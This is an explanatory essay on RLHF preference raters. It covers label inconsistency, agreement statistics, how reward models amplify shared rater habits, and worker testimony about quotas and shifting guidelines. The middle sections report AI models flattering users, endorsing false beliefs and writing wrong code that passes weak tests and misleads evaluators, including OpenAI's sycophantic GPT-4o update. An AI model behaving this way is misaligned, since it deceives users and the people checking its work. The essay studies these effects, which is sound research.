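*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) rechecked both datasets with a smaller version of GPT-4o as the judge. The judge model classified 82.2 percent of the preferred replies in Peking's data as unsafe, and 87.2 percent of the rejected replies in Anthropic's single-exchange conversations as safe. Kumar and colleagues describe these labels as inconsistent, and they are inconsistent for the purpose of training models on clear pairs of safe and unsafe replies. But raters had to pick one of two replies, so the one they preferred could still be unsafe. Ji and colleagues print a comparison in which both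 replies explain how to break into a government database. The raters marked both as unsafe and then recorded which was less harmful, as the task required. In this case, having to choose between two replies distorted the policy more than the raters' discretion did.

Changing the written policy also changes which labels look wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) reassessed Peking's labels under a different set of safety rules. The labels that flipped were mostly on borderline replies, such as those that gave potentially dangerous facts in a neutral tone.

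The best evidence that some labels are arbitrary comes from comparing each rater's scores for the same or nearly the same material. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two newer datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated two differently worded requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and scored one 100 for harm and the other 0.

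Such extremes were not typical, but smaller contradictions were common. In PRISM, the same person scored 20 percent of near-duplicates at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, the researchers identified three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, and raters scored them more than 15 points apart in 29 percent of cases. Each rater is compared only with themselves, so disagreement between rater and judge can't explain these contradictions. They persisted among people who passed attention checks, and raters' backgrounds and political views predicted them poorly. That fits Lipsky's doubts about explaining practice by who does the job, although the study didn't test working conditions.

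Inconsistent raters also judged prompts less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Random answers would produce part of this gap, because they pull the scores of very harmful prompts toward the middle. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Whatever the cause, a company that screens out inconsistent raters may enforce a stricter policy without changing its written rules.

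A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass this consistency test, even if the guidelines' writers meant "informative". The test also needs repeated items, which the most widely used datasets rarely contain. The data behind commercial chatbots is even harder for outsiders to test. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of developers' disclosures, found that Google had not said how much preference data it collected for its Gemini models, whether it filtered the data, or how it trained the raters.

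### How often raters agree with each other

Developers more often publish a simpler figure, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same reply. Later accounts sometimes misreport it. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) gives 76 percent for OpenAI's raters and 63 percent for Anthropic's. The original OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), instead reports 72.6 percent among the raters who produced the training data for InstructGPT and 77.3 percent among a separate group. The 63 percent figure is for agreement between Anthropic's workers and its researchers, not among the workers.

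The table adds figures from four other projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) asked people to compare summaries, and *RMB* (2024) used students to test reward models. *BeaverTails* (2023) and *Safe RLHF* (2023) are related to the Peking dataset.

| Source | Who and what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize* | Raters with each other | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize* | Researchers with each other | 73% |
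| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced training data | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate, unscreened raters | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Workers with researchers | About 63% |
| *BeaverTails* | Whether a single reply is safe | 81.7% |
| *BeaverTails* | Which reply is less harmful | 60.9% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Which reply is safer | 66.5% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Which reply is better overall | 61.7% |
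| Ji and colleagues | Raters with quality inspectors | 85.1% |
| *RMB* | Which reply is more helpful | 70% |
| *RMB* | Which reply is more harmless | 86% |

Two people who each toss a coin agree half the time, so these figures overstate how consistent the raters are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. If *pₑ* is 50 percent, an agreement of 63 percent gives a kappa of 0.26, and 73 percent gives 0.46.

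The wording of the question seems to affect agreement as much as who the raters are. The *BeaverTails* raters agreed far more often on whether a reply was safe than on which of two replies was less harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall verdict, which supports Coyne's advice to split the task.

High agreement doesn't show that raters followed the written policy. If a second person gave the same ten answers as the rater in the invented example, the two would agree completely, but arbitrariness would still be 25 percent. Something like this happened at Anthropic. The company told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest, but the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Workers who don't click the links will tend to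 agree that the reply with links looks better, so they will reward links even though the written policy doesn't ask for them.

OpenAI's project shows that raters can also agree on a policy the researchers don't ultimately want. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. An agreement rate of 73 percent doesn't indicate which order the raters were following.

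Some projects also raise agreement by design. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgments of each comparison, kept the three closest to one another, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. This may remove careless labels, but it also removes the cases where the guidelines left raters the most discretion. At Peking, raters saw GPT-4's suggested label and analysis before deciding. GPT-4 then inspected a fifth of each batch, and the team sent back any batch in which too many labels failed. Ji and colleagues introduced these inspections because the human inspectors couldn't keep up. The raters' 82.3 percent agreement with GPT-4 is therefore not an independent check on either. GPT-4's role may also partly explain why Buyl and colleagues found low arbitrariness in this dataset, since they used its successor as their judge.

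## How raters' shared habits pass into a trained model

A habit that many raters share, such as the Anthropic workers' liking for web links, can end up stronger in the trained chatbot than in the raters. How much stronger depends on how the developer turns labels into rewards and how hard it trains the chatbot to earn them.

### From choices to rewards

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which Buyl and colleagues also used to rank principles. It turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of preference. If the first reply has reward *r₁* and the second has reward *r₂*, then

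Pr(a rater prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r₁* − *r₂*))

Equal rewards give each reply a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 1 gives the first reply a 73 percent chance. The developer runs the formula backwards, looking for rewards that match the raters' choices. If a share *p* of the labels favor the first reply, the best-fitting gap is

*r₁* − *r₂* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Training a reward model on many raters' labels works well if each label is a noisy reading of one true preference. If two replies are equally good and each rater's mistakes are as likely to favor one as the other, the first reply's share of 10,000 labels will usually be within a point of 50 percent, so the gap between their rewards will be close to zero. But when many raters make mistakes in the same direction, the mistakes don't cancel, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

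### From 59 percent to 97

Suppose a user has just lost a job, and a chatbot produces two equally good replies. The first opens with sympathy and the second with practical steps. Raters make 70 percent of the labels in a normal state and choose the first reply half the time. They make the other 30 percent under strain and choose the first reply 80 percent of the time. These numbers are invented. The average preference for the first reply is

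0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59

The reward gap is therefore ln(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If λ is the weight of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new odds = starting odds × e^((*r₁* − *r₂*) / λ)

With even starting odds and a λ of 0.1, the new odds are e^3.6, or about 38 to 1, so the chatbot gives the sympathetic reply about 97 percent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other penalty weights, and for a case where raters make only 10 percent of the labels under strain.

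| Penalty weight λ | First reply's share, 30% of labels under strain | First reply's share, 10% of labels under strain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 77% |

The chatbot copies the raters' average at a penalty weight of 1 and exaggerates it at lower weights. A moderation team with the same habit would lean toward one option in 59 percent of close cases, so this kind of drift can be much larger in a trained model than in the people who caused it. The 97 percent figure is not a forecast, because real training usually stops short of the ideal result and a given penalty weight means different things on different reward scales.

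The raters' shared habit matters much less when one reply is clearly better, so under strong training it mostly affects near-ties. If raters chose the first reply 30 percent of the time normally and 60 percent under strain, the average would be 39 percent. At a weight of 0.1, the chatbot would still give the second reply about 99 percent of the time.

### Why a thousand labels can count as fifty

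Raters who work for the same contractor on the same shifts may make similar choices for reasons unrelated to the replies. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if people in a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all answer identically. If *N* raters give one label each and work in groups of *n*, the effective number of independent labels is

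*N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 within each group. Their labels carry only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The expected average stays at 59 percent, but the margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 14, so the developer could no longer distinguish the habit from an even split.

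Hiring more people into the same five groups barely helps, because the effective number of raters can never exceed 5 / 0.1, or 50. Recruiting new groups helps because it raises that limit. Nobody has directly measured ρ among preference raters, so the true loss in effective raters could be much smaller or larger.

### Whether strain changes what raters prefer

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strained raters like those in the example exist, and that people who work under lasting distress come to prefer replies that sympathize at once, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. The distress could come from the preference work itself, when prompts describe abuse or self-harm, or carry over from safety labelling that the same people do for the same contractor.

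This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The paper reports no measured shift in any rater, and the reports of strain that it cites come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. It makes five predictions:

1. The more distressing content raters have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Chatbots show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
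3. Chatbots trained with different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When a user is in distress, affected chatbots offer more validation relative to coping advice and referrals.
5. On prompts where a chatbot might either refuse or offer support, such as hints of suicidal thoughts, affected chatbots lean toward support.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company could produce most of the other patterns by deliberately designing its chatbot to comfort grieving people. They compare their hypothesis with a benchmark in which training for warmth makes a chatbot warmer by the same amount on every topic. This benchmark is weak, since few designers would want as much sympathy in an answer about tax law as in one about a death.

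The proposed audit would give each chatbot 200 prompts and measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. The planned pilot uses three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. It can show whether the measures are reliable, but not whether strain on raters caused the features it measures, partly because GPT-4o, not people, rated the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training.

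A company could test the hypothesis more directly by showing randomly chosen raters the same pairs of replies before and after a block of distressing work. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

### When training makes a chatbot more agreeable

Raters don't have to be under strain to like replies that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this preference makes a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let *s* be the share of replies that endorse the belief before training. If training is weak, the change in that share is approximately

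*s*(1 − *s*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / λ

With an even split, a reward gap of 0.36 and a λ of 1, this gives a rise of 9 points, which matches the first row of the table. If only 1 percent of the starting model's answers endorse the belief, *s*(1 − *s*) is about 0.01 and the rise is tiny. Amplification should therefore be worst on questions where the starting model's answers are most evenly split.

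Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without causing agreement to earn a higher average reward. For example, they might compare one agreeing reply with ten corrections, preferring the agreeing reply to each of nine corrections 55 percent of the time but choosing the tenth correction over it 95 percent of the time. The average reward is then about 0.11 higher for the corrections, because the strong preference for the tenth outweighs the nine slight preferences for agreement. Average rewards are less reliable for predicting the result of strong training, since a few replies with extreme rewards can dominate it.

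Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The replies that endorsed the mistake earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

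This is good evidence that a bias in the reward changes behavior in the predicted direction. It is weaker evidence about raters, because a reward model may also score a false reply higher when it fails to detect the error. The researchers conjecture that the bias is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since people like having their own misconceptions confirmed. Anthropic collected its 2022 data this way, but nobody seems to have tested the conjecture.

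### Habits that researchers have measured

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one reply contained jargon, the labels favored it 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of replies that differed mainly in jargon, and the reward models' preferences differed from those of most human judges on more than half of the pairs. Training had apparently turned a slight preference for jargon in the labels into a strong one in the models.

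Their figures for lists show an even larger gap between labels and reward models. The labels favored the reply with a list 65.5 percent of the time, while the models favored it in 89.5 percent of the controlled pairs. But much of that gap probably comes from the cleaner comparison, because people who judged the controlled pairs favored lists about as often as the models did.

Raters also seem to like familiar wording, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of replies with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful. According to the paper's formula, when replies are equally good, training raises each one's starting probability to a power greater than 1. If two equally good jokes start at 60 and 40 percent and the power is 5, the trained chatbot tells the first one 88 percent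 of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this kind of effect persists as the preference data grows, but that some models turn out too varied instead.

The evidence on vocabulary is weaker. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before and after training on human feedback. Use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 times per million words. They also asked people in Africa and Southeast Asia, where companies often recruit raters, to compare research summaries. In 52.4 percent of 4,039 ratings, participants preferred summaries with many of the words the later version overuses.

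Those ratings came from only 213 people, so they weren't independent. The researchers' model, which allows for differences between people and between summaries, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only one and a half standard errors from an even split. Although "nuanced" had grown in use more than any other word, raters preferred the summaries containing it only 46.6 percent of the time.

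Wen and colleagues deliberately built their evaluators' habit of light testing into the reward. In a pilot, the student evaluators checked each computer program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. After this training, human approval rose by 14.3 points while correctness barely changed. Some of the model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often. The comparison shows that the flawed reward caused these problems, but it doesn't show that a reward model would have learned the habit from labels.

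In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which weakened its main reward signal. The raters here were users, many of whom presumably liked being agreed with. The update also adjusted the chatbot's default personality, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

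OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the other case, in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward for a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to replies with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also spread to replies without the personality. OpenAI does not trace the reward's bias to human raters, but its account shows that a reward can affect behavior well outside the setting it was meant for.

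### Checks that miss a shared habit

Agreement checks can make a shared habit worse. In the job-loss example, two raters in a normal state agree half the time, while two raters under strain agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A manager who judged quality by agreement would prefer the strained raters' work. If the developer kept only comparisons on which two raters agreed, the share favoring the first reply would rise from 59 percent to about two-thirds. A majority vote among five raters would have a similar effect.

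Gold-standard items have clear answers, so a rater whose habit affects only near-ties can pass all of them. Attention checks can also miss gradual changes in a rater's accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images with 10 attention checks mixed in. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply and did poorly on the checks. Two others changed more gradually and passed. The paper selected these three because their accuracy drifted, so they don't show how common the problem is.

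Developers usually test a reward model on labels held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same raters produced those labels, the test has the same bias as the training data. A reward model that always favored the sympathetic reply would match 59 percent of the labels in such a test, but only 50 percent of labels from unstrained raters.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) found that language models often did worse on examples from annotators whose work was not in the training data, and recommended testing on data from a separate set of annotators. Such a test would expose personal quirks but miss habits that come from working conditions, unless the new annotators worked under different conditions.

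Using several language models as judges doesn't guarantee independent judgments either. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that models agreed more with each other than with human labels.

Developers can correct a known habit. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra examples in which the reply with the unwanted feature was marked as worse, and the models' average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from replies that agree with the user to stop sycophancy from growing, though they have not tested this in training. In the job-loss example, taking 0.36 off the first reply's reward would restore the even split. Both methods require someone to identify the habit first. OpenAI began counting goblins only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and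 asked colleagues to add the word to a check.

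## What moderators and raters report about their work

Reviewers can explain whether they read both replies, ran out of time or guessed what a supervisor wanted, which a preference label doesn't record. Their accounts are a poor guide to how often something happens, but they include reasons that audits of labels and comparisons of approval rates leave out.

### Whom the researchers reached

*Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) studies how moderators at leading Chinese platforms make discretionary decisions. *Interpretation Makes All the Difference* (Gan, 2023), a Stanford honors thesis, examines how TikTok moderators deal with ambiguity. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026), Shulruff and Menking interviewed people who work in "trust and safety", the industry's name for work on harmful content and behavior. Most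 were managers or directors. For *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), Blackwell ran workshops with people ranging from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents.

The most detailed figures on raters come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers research their own workplaces and publish the results as reports, films or comics. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), by Aapti Institute and the German government's development agency, GIZ, covers working conditions in Africa and Asia. A companion report by the same two organizations covers algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time and score work.

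In 2025 Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose staff rate Google's AI products. The sociologist Casilli (2025), whom the article quotes, reprinted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, the journalist Cox (2026) spoke to contractors who train chatbots.

| Source | Setting | People and method |
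|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Zhang | Leading Chinese platforms | Qualitative data on moderators' decisions |
| Gan | TikTok | Interviews with moderators, and public materials |
| Shulruff and Menking | Mostly North America | Interviews with 47 current or former professionals, 2023–24 |
| Blackwell | Technology firms and civil society | Design workshops with 33 professionals |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | United States | Survey of 160 data workers, 15 of them also interviewed, April–July 2025 |
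| Data Workers' Inquiry | Six countries, including Kenya, Syria and Brazil | 19 workers researching conditions with their colleagues |
| Aapti Institute and GIZ | Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia | Over 35 expert interviews and three group consultations |
| Bansal | GlobalLogic | Interviews with ten current and former raters |
| Cox | OpenAI and other AI companies | Interviews with four contractors, and leaked documents |

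None of these samples is random. The union tested its questionnaire on members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. TechEquity and AWU-CWA said on the sign-up page, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support organizations trying to build worker power. Raters who were content with their jobs had less reason to answer. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the survey's percentages could be far from the true figures for all American raters.

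Shulruff and Menking's sample probably leans the other way, because it mostly leaves out people who burned out and left the industry. They recruited at industry events and through participants' contacts. Nearly three-quarters of their interviewees had at least ten years' experience, and all but two still worked in technology.

Secrecy agreements further limit which workers researchers can hear from. Blackwell explains that companies impose strict agreements and that frequent layoffs make employees more nervous about talking. Cox's contractors had no permission to speak to the press. Workers who talk anyway may be unusually angry, and researchers can rarely check their accounts against the posts or replies they describe.

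### Time targets

In the union's survey, 69 percent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60 percent escalated or skipped tasks for this reason at least once in a while, and 33 percent did so frequently every week.

When a rater skips a task, someone else decides it, or sometimes no one does. If raters mostly skip long or complicated replies, the dataset will contain fewer judgments of those replies, even if every label is correct. The reward model will then have less training data for the replies where more data would help most.

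Other workers finish their tasks but do them less thoroughly. A rater at Telus, one of the contractors in the survey, had to decide whether YouTube videos broke the rules. A video could last three hours, but the task was estimated at five minutes, and a rater who took ten was still paid for five. The rater therefore rushed and said that accuracy suffered. The rater gave no example of a wrong verdict, but someone who watches so little of a long video will usually see nothing wrong and let it pass.

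A former worker for Outlier, a task platform, described tasks that paid nothing if they weren't finished within an hour. In another project, testers had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. This rule gave testers a reason to report doubtful cases as misbehavior, although the worker didn't mention doing so.

How much raters and moderators can avoid slow tasks depends on the software. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily choose tasks from a dashboard, according to the leaked material that Cox saw. An expert told Aapti Institute and GIZ that moderators could not skip any of the "tickets" in their queue. Project Lily's raters could therefore leave slow conversations to colleagues, while those moderators would have to save time within each case.

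In much of their testimony about speed, workers describe hardship but don't say whether the pace changed their decisions. Aapti Institute and GIZ heard of a 50-second limit per task and of workplaces that did not tolerate a single mistake. In a video for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a Brazilian worker called Ruba describes strict control of time and quality. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater in Texas, told Bansal that having to complete dozens of ten-minute tasks a day led to panic attacks.

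### Guidelines that change or conflict

Blackwell notes that moderators have to memorize complicated policies that change frequently and apply them within seconds. Raters report the same problem. One fact checker in Florida told the union's researchers that instructions often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of all unusable work.

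Sawyer said Google's chatbot previously could not use racial slurs at all. From February 2025, it could repeat a slur the user had typed but could not introduce one. In April, GlobalLogic gave raters a document that applied the same distinction to harassment, sexually explicit material, violence and lies. A reply that a rater would have marked as a violation in 2024 could therefore pass in 2025.

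If raters followed the new document, this was a change in written policy rather than drift. But Google told the Guardian that its hate speech policies had not changed. In December 2024 it had added an exception to its public rules for cases where benefits to the public, such as art or education, substantially outweigh the harm. If a user types a racist insult and asks the chatbot to repeat it for fun, the raters' document would allow the reply, although it has no obvious public benefit. A rater could therefore follow the internal guideline and still depart from the public one, like the Massachusetts caseworker whose handbook contradicted the regulation.

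Vague guidelines leave raters to settle conflicts themselves. Under one Project Lily guide, replies should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", while other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Each rater has to decide where warmth becomes flattery. Cox doesn't report how individual raters decided, and two conscientious people could easily decide differently.

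Zhao and Zhang call this kind of freedom among moderators "bounded discretion". In their account, moderators on the Chinese platforms balance the sometimes conflicting demands of different institutions, partly through unspoken interaction with the others involved. The moderators' inconsistencies then become part of how the platform is governed. This is close to Lipsky's claim that frontline decisions add up to the policy. The limits on discretion probably differ on platforms that answer to other governments.

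TikTok's moderators had another way to deal with uncertainty. Gan argues that they coped with high pressure and limited control by identifying with the company, whose culture gave them reasons to follow its guidelines and decision-making norms. They eventually stopped identifying with it when they burned out or became disillusioned. A moderator might therefore read the same unclear rule differently after a year in the job, but confirming this would require following that person's decisions over time.

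Managers also complain of having too little control. Shulruff and Menking describe them as having responsibility but limited autonomy. They summarize a study by Moran and colleagues, who interviewed 20 professionals and found that policy wording often fitted real cases badly. A manager who sees that a rule doesn't work may thus lack the power to change it.

Researchers disagree about whose interests these managers serve. Shulruff and Menking found that a wish to protect users motivated their interviewees. Denyer Willis, who conducted 64 interviews and observed a group drawn from several companies, concluded that such professionals focus mainly on protecting their employers. Interviewees have a reason to describe their motives favorably, so the observation gives that conclusion some added weight. Both findings could also be true of the same manager, who may sincerely want to protect users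 but put the employer first when protecting them becomes expensive.

### Scores that reward matching the checker

Only 14 percent of the union's respondents said their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to remain in good standing. Another 50 percent found the standards somewhat unclear, and 36 percent found them very unclear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97 percent accuracy using guidance documents that did not cover the range of replies that came up in daily work.

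A 97 percent accuracy target is reasonable for questions with fixed answers, but much less so if "accurate" means that a checker agrees. OpenAI's early raters agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, so few people could honestly match a checker on 97 percent of tasks like those.

Suppose a rater thinks reply A is better but expects 60 percent of checkers to prefer B. An honest answer then has only a 40 percent chance of matching the checker, so a score based on matching rewards the rater for giving an answer they think is wrong. If other raters reason the same way, agreement rises and the developer learns less about what any of them think.

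After a GlobalLogic rater submitted a rating, other raters judged the same case, and those who disagreed held a "consensus meeting". One rater told Bansal that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the answer. Casilli commented that such discussions can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group.

This is one person's description, and some of the changed answers may have been corrections. But the final record would show agreement whether one rater had persuaded the other or worn them down. To find out how often raters are worn down, a company could keep the ratings from before the meeting and ask a third person who had not seen them to judge a sample of the disputed cases.

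Appeals could also protect a rater who is right and outvoted. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their response. In such disputes, managers often avoided the work of a proper appeal and told workers to raise their average by completing more good tasks. The worker didn't report answering differently afterwards, but this advice makes it easier to accept a wrong correction than to contest it.

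Keeping a check secret makes it harder to cheat, but it also leaves honest raters to guess what the checker wants. A document Cox obtained tells the people who review OpenAI's contractors not to explain why they suspect someone of using AI, since an explanation would make AI use easier to hide. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, was told something similar about suspensions and scammers. She objected that honest workers also lose their income without learning why.

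### Raters who stop judging

Some contractors let a chatbot make the decision. One told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that companies kept dismissing them for it. Another, who had lost a job this way, said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which hires contractors to review ChatGPT-related material, replied that its contracts prohibit this and that it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it catches.

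A label produced this way presents a language model's preference as a person's. Even if the label is good, the developer has paid for an independent human judgment and not received one. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, but a contractor who copies only the model's choice of reply and waits a few minutes before submitting it would leave little trace.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies either picked replies at random or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. This person doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others rated the same prompts. That doubt is reasonable if saboteurs are rare. If raters can identify the better reply 80 percent of the time, and 5 percent of them always choose the one they think is worse, the better reply still gets 77 percent of the labels, though a habit shared by most raters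 would do more damage.

These two contractors admitted more directly than anyone else interviewed that they had changed their decisions, and neither gave caseload as the reason. Using AI to get through joyless work resembles coping in Lipsky's sense, but the sabotage was a protest, so giving that contractor more time per task would probably not have produced better labels.

### Fear of losing the work

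In the union's survey, 31 percent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. A former Outlier worker spent three months suspended for supposedly violating community guidelines, and the replies from support looked automated. The worker regained access only because a manager intervened. The worker concluded that software had raised the flag without good reason.

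People with steadier contracts had similar worries. One rater recalled that the person in charge of Google rating projects told a meeting that workers had to get their times down or lose their jobs. The week after Bansal's article appeared, Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relayed a report of mass dismissals. AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* links the earlier dismissal and reinstatement of raters at Appen, another contractor, to a pattern of retaliation against technology workers who organize.

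In these accounts, fear mostly changed workers' decisions about which work to accept. A GlobalLogic prompt writer felt forced to sign a waiver for sensitive content. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying and cats being tortured kept taking such tasks because refusing them might have meant getting no work at all. No one described changing a verdict on a post or a reply for fear of suspension, although the raters who gave way in consensus meetings may have had suspension in mind.

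Fear can also stop workers from complaining to the people who write the rules. A Texas worker with post-traumatic stress disorder said the worst part was having to stay silent and keep working, because complaining could mean losing the job. A rater who is afraid to report an unworkable rule has to keep applying it or quietly find a way around it.

Aapti Institute and GIZ cite a study by Grohmann and colleagues of a worker who did small online tasks and, when platforms removed the worker's accounts, kept working through relatives' accounts. This could undermine quality checks, because if two of those accounts labelled the same item, the developer would count one person's opinion as agreement between two independent raters.

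Sometimes a company withdraws the work from everyone. In a contribution to the Data Workers' Inquiry, Mophat Okinyi examines how the platform Remotasks shut down thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024. Those workers lost income, but the closure came too late to affect the labels they had already produced.

### Google's contracted raters

Workers have complained about time pressure since the early days of Google's chatbot. In May 2023, a worker for Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace of the work would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, "faulty" and "dangerous". OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked* quotes a Bloomberg report in which contract workers described judging answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Some deadlines were as short as three minutes.

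GlobalLogic began this work in 2023 with 25 "super raters", its term for its more specialized staff, and expanded the group to almost 2,000. Super raters earned from $21 an hour and generalists from $16. One rater who joined in early 2024 at first had 30 minutes for each task. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate replies of around 500 words each, sometimes more.

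Halving the total time cuts the time for checking by more than half, because reading still takes as long. Two 500-word replies take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, which would leave 26 minutes for checking under the old 30-minute limit and 11 under the new 15-minute one. The rater said the shorter limit made her doubt the quality of her work, but she didn't identify a rating that it changed.

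Managers first told Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in fall 2024, that quality mattered more than quantity, but within days they were asking why she had spent an hour on a task. Two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done" and not to worry about what she was putting out. By then she was also entering information herself, including chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject on which she had no expertise. Her account is evidence that a supervisor changed the standard orally, so someone who read only the written guidelines would not know about the change.

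In December 2024 Google changed what raters should do when they lacked expertise. TechCrunch, which had seen the internal guidance, first reported the change, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the old and new wording. Raters had previously been told to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to judge the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

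Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Suppose one reply to such a question is correct but badly organized, and the other is easy to read but recommends a dangerous dose. A rater who judges only the presentation will favor the second. This does no harm if Google uses the rating only as evidence about presentation. But if Google combines it with other ratings into an overall score and ignores the rater's note, the dangerous reply will score higher because it is easy to read.

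Under the new rule, raters could no longer refuse a task, but they gained a different kind of discretion because they had to decide which parts of it they understood. The experiments with crowdworkers suggest that people can misjudge how much they understand, especially when a reply sounds confident.

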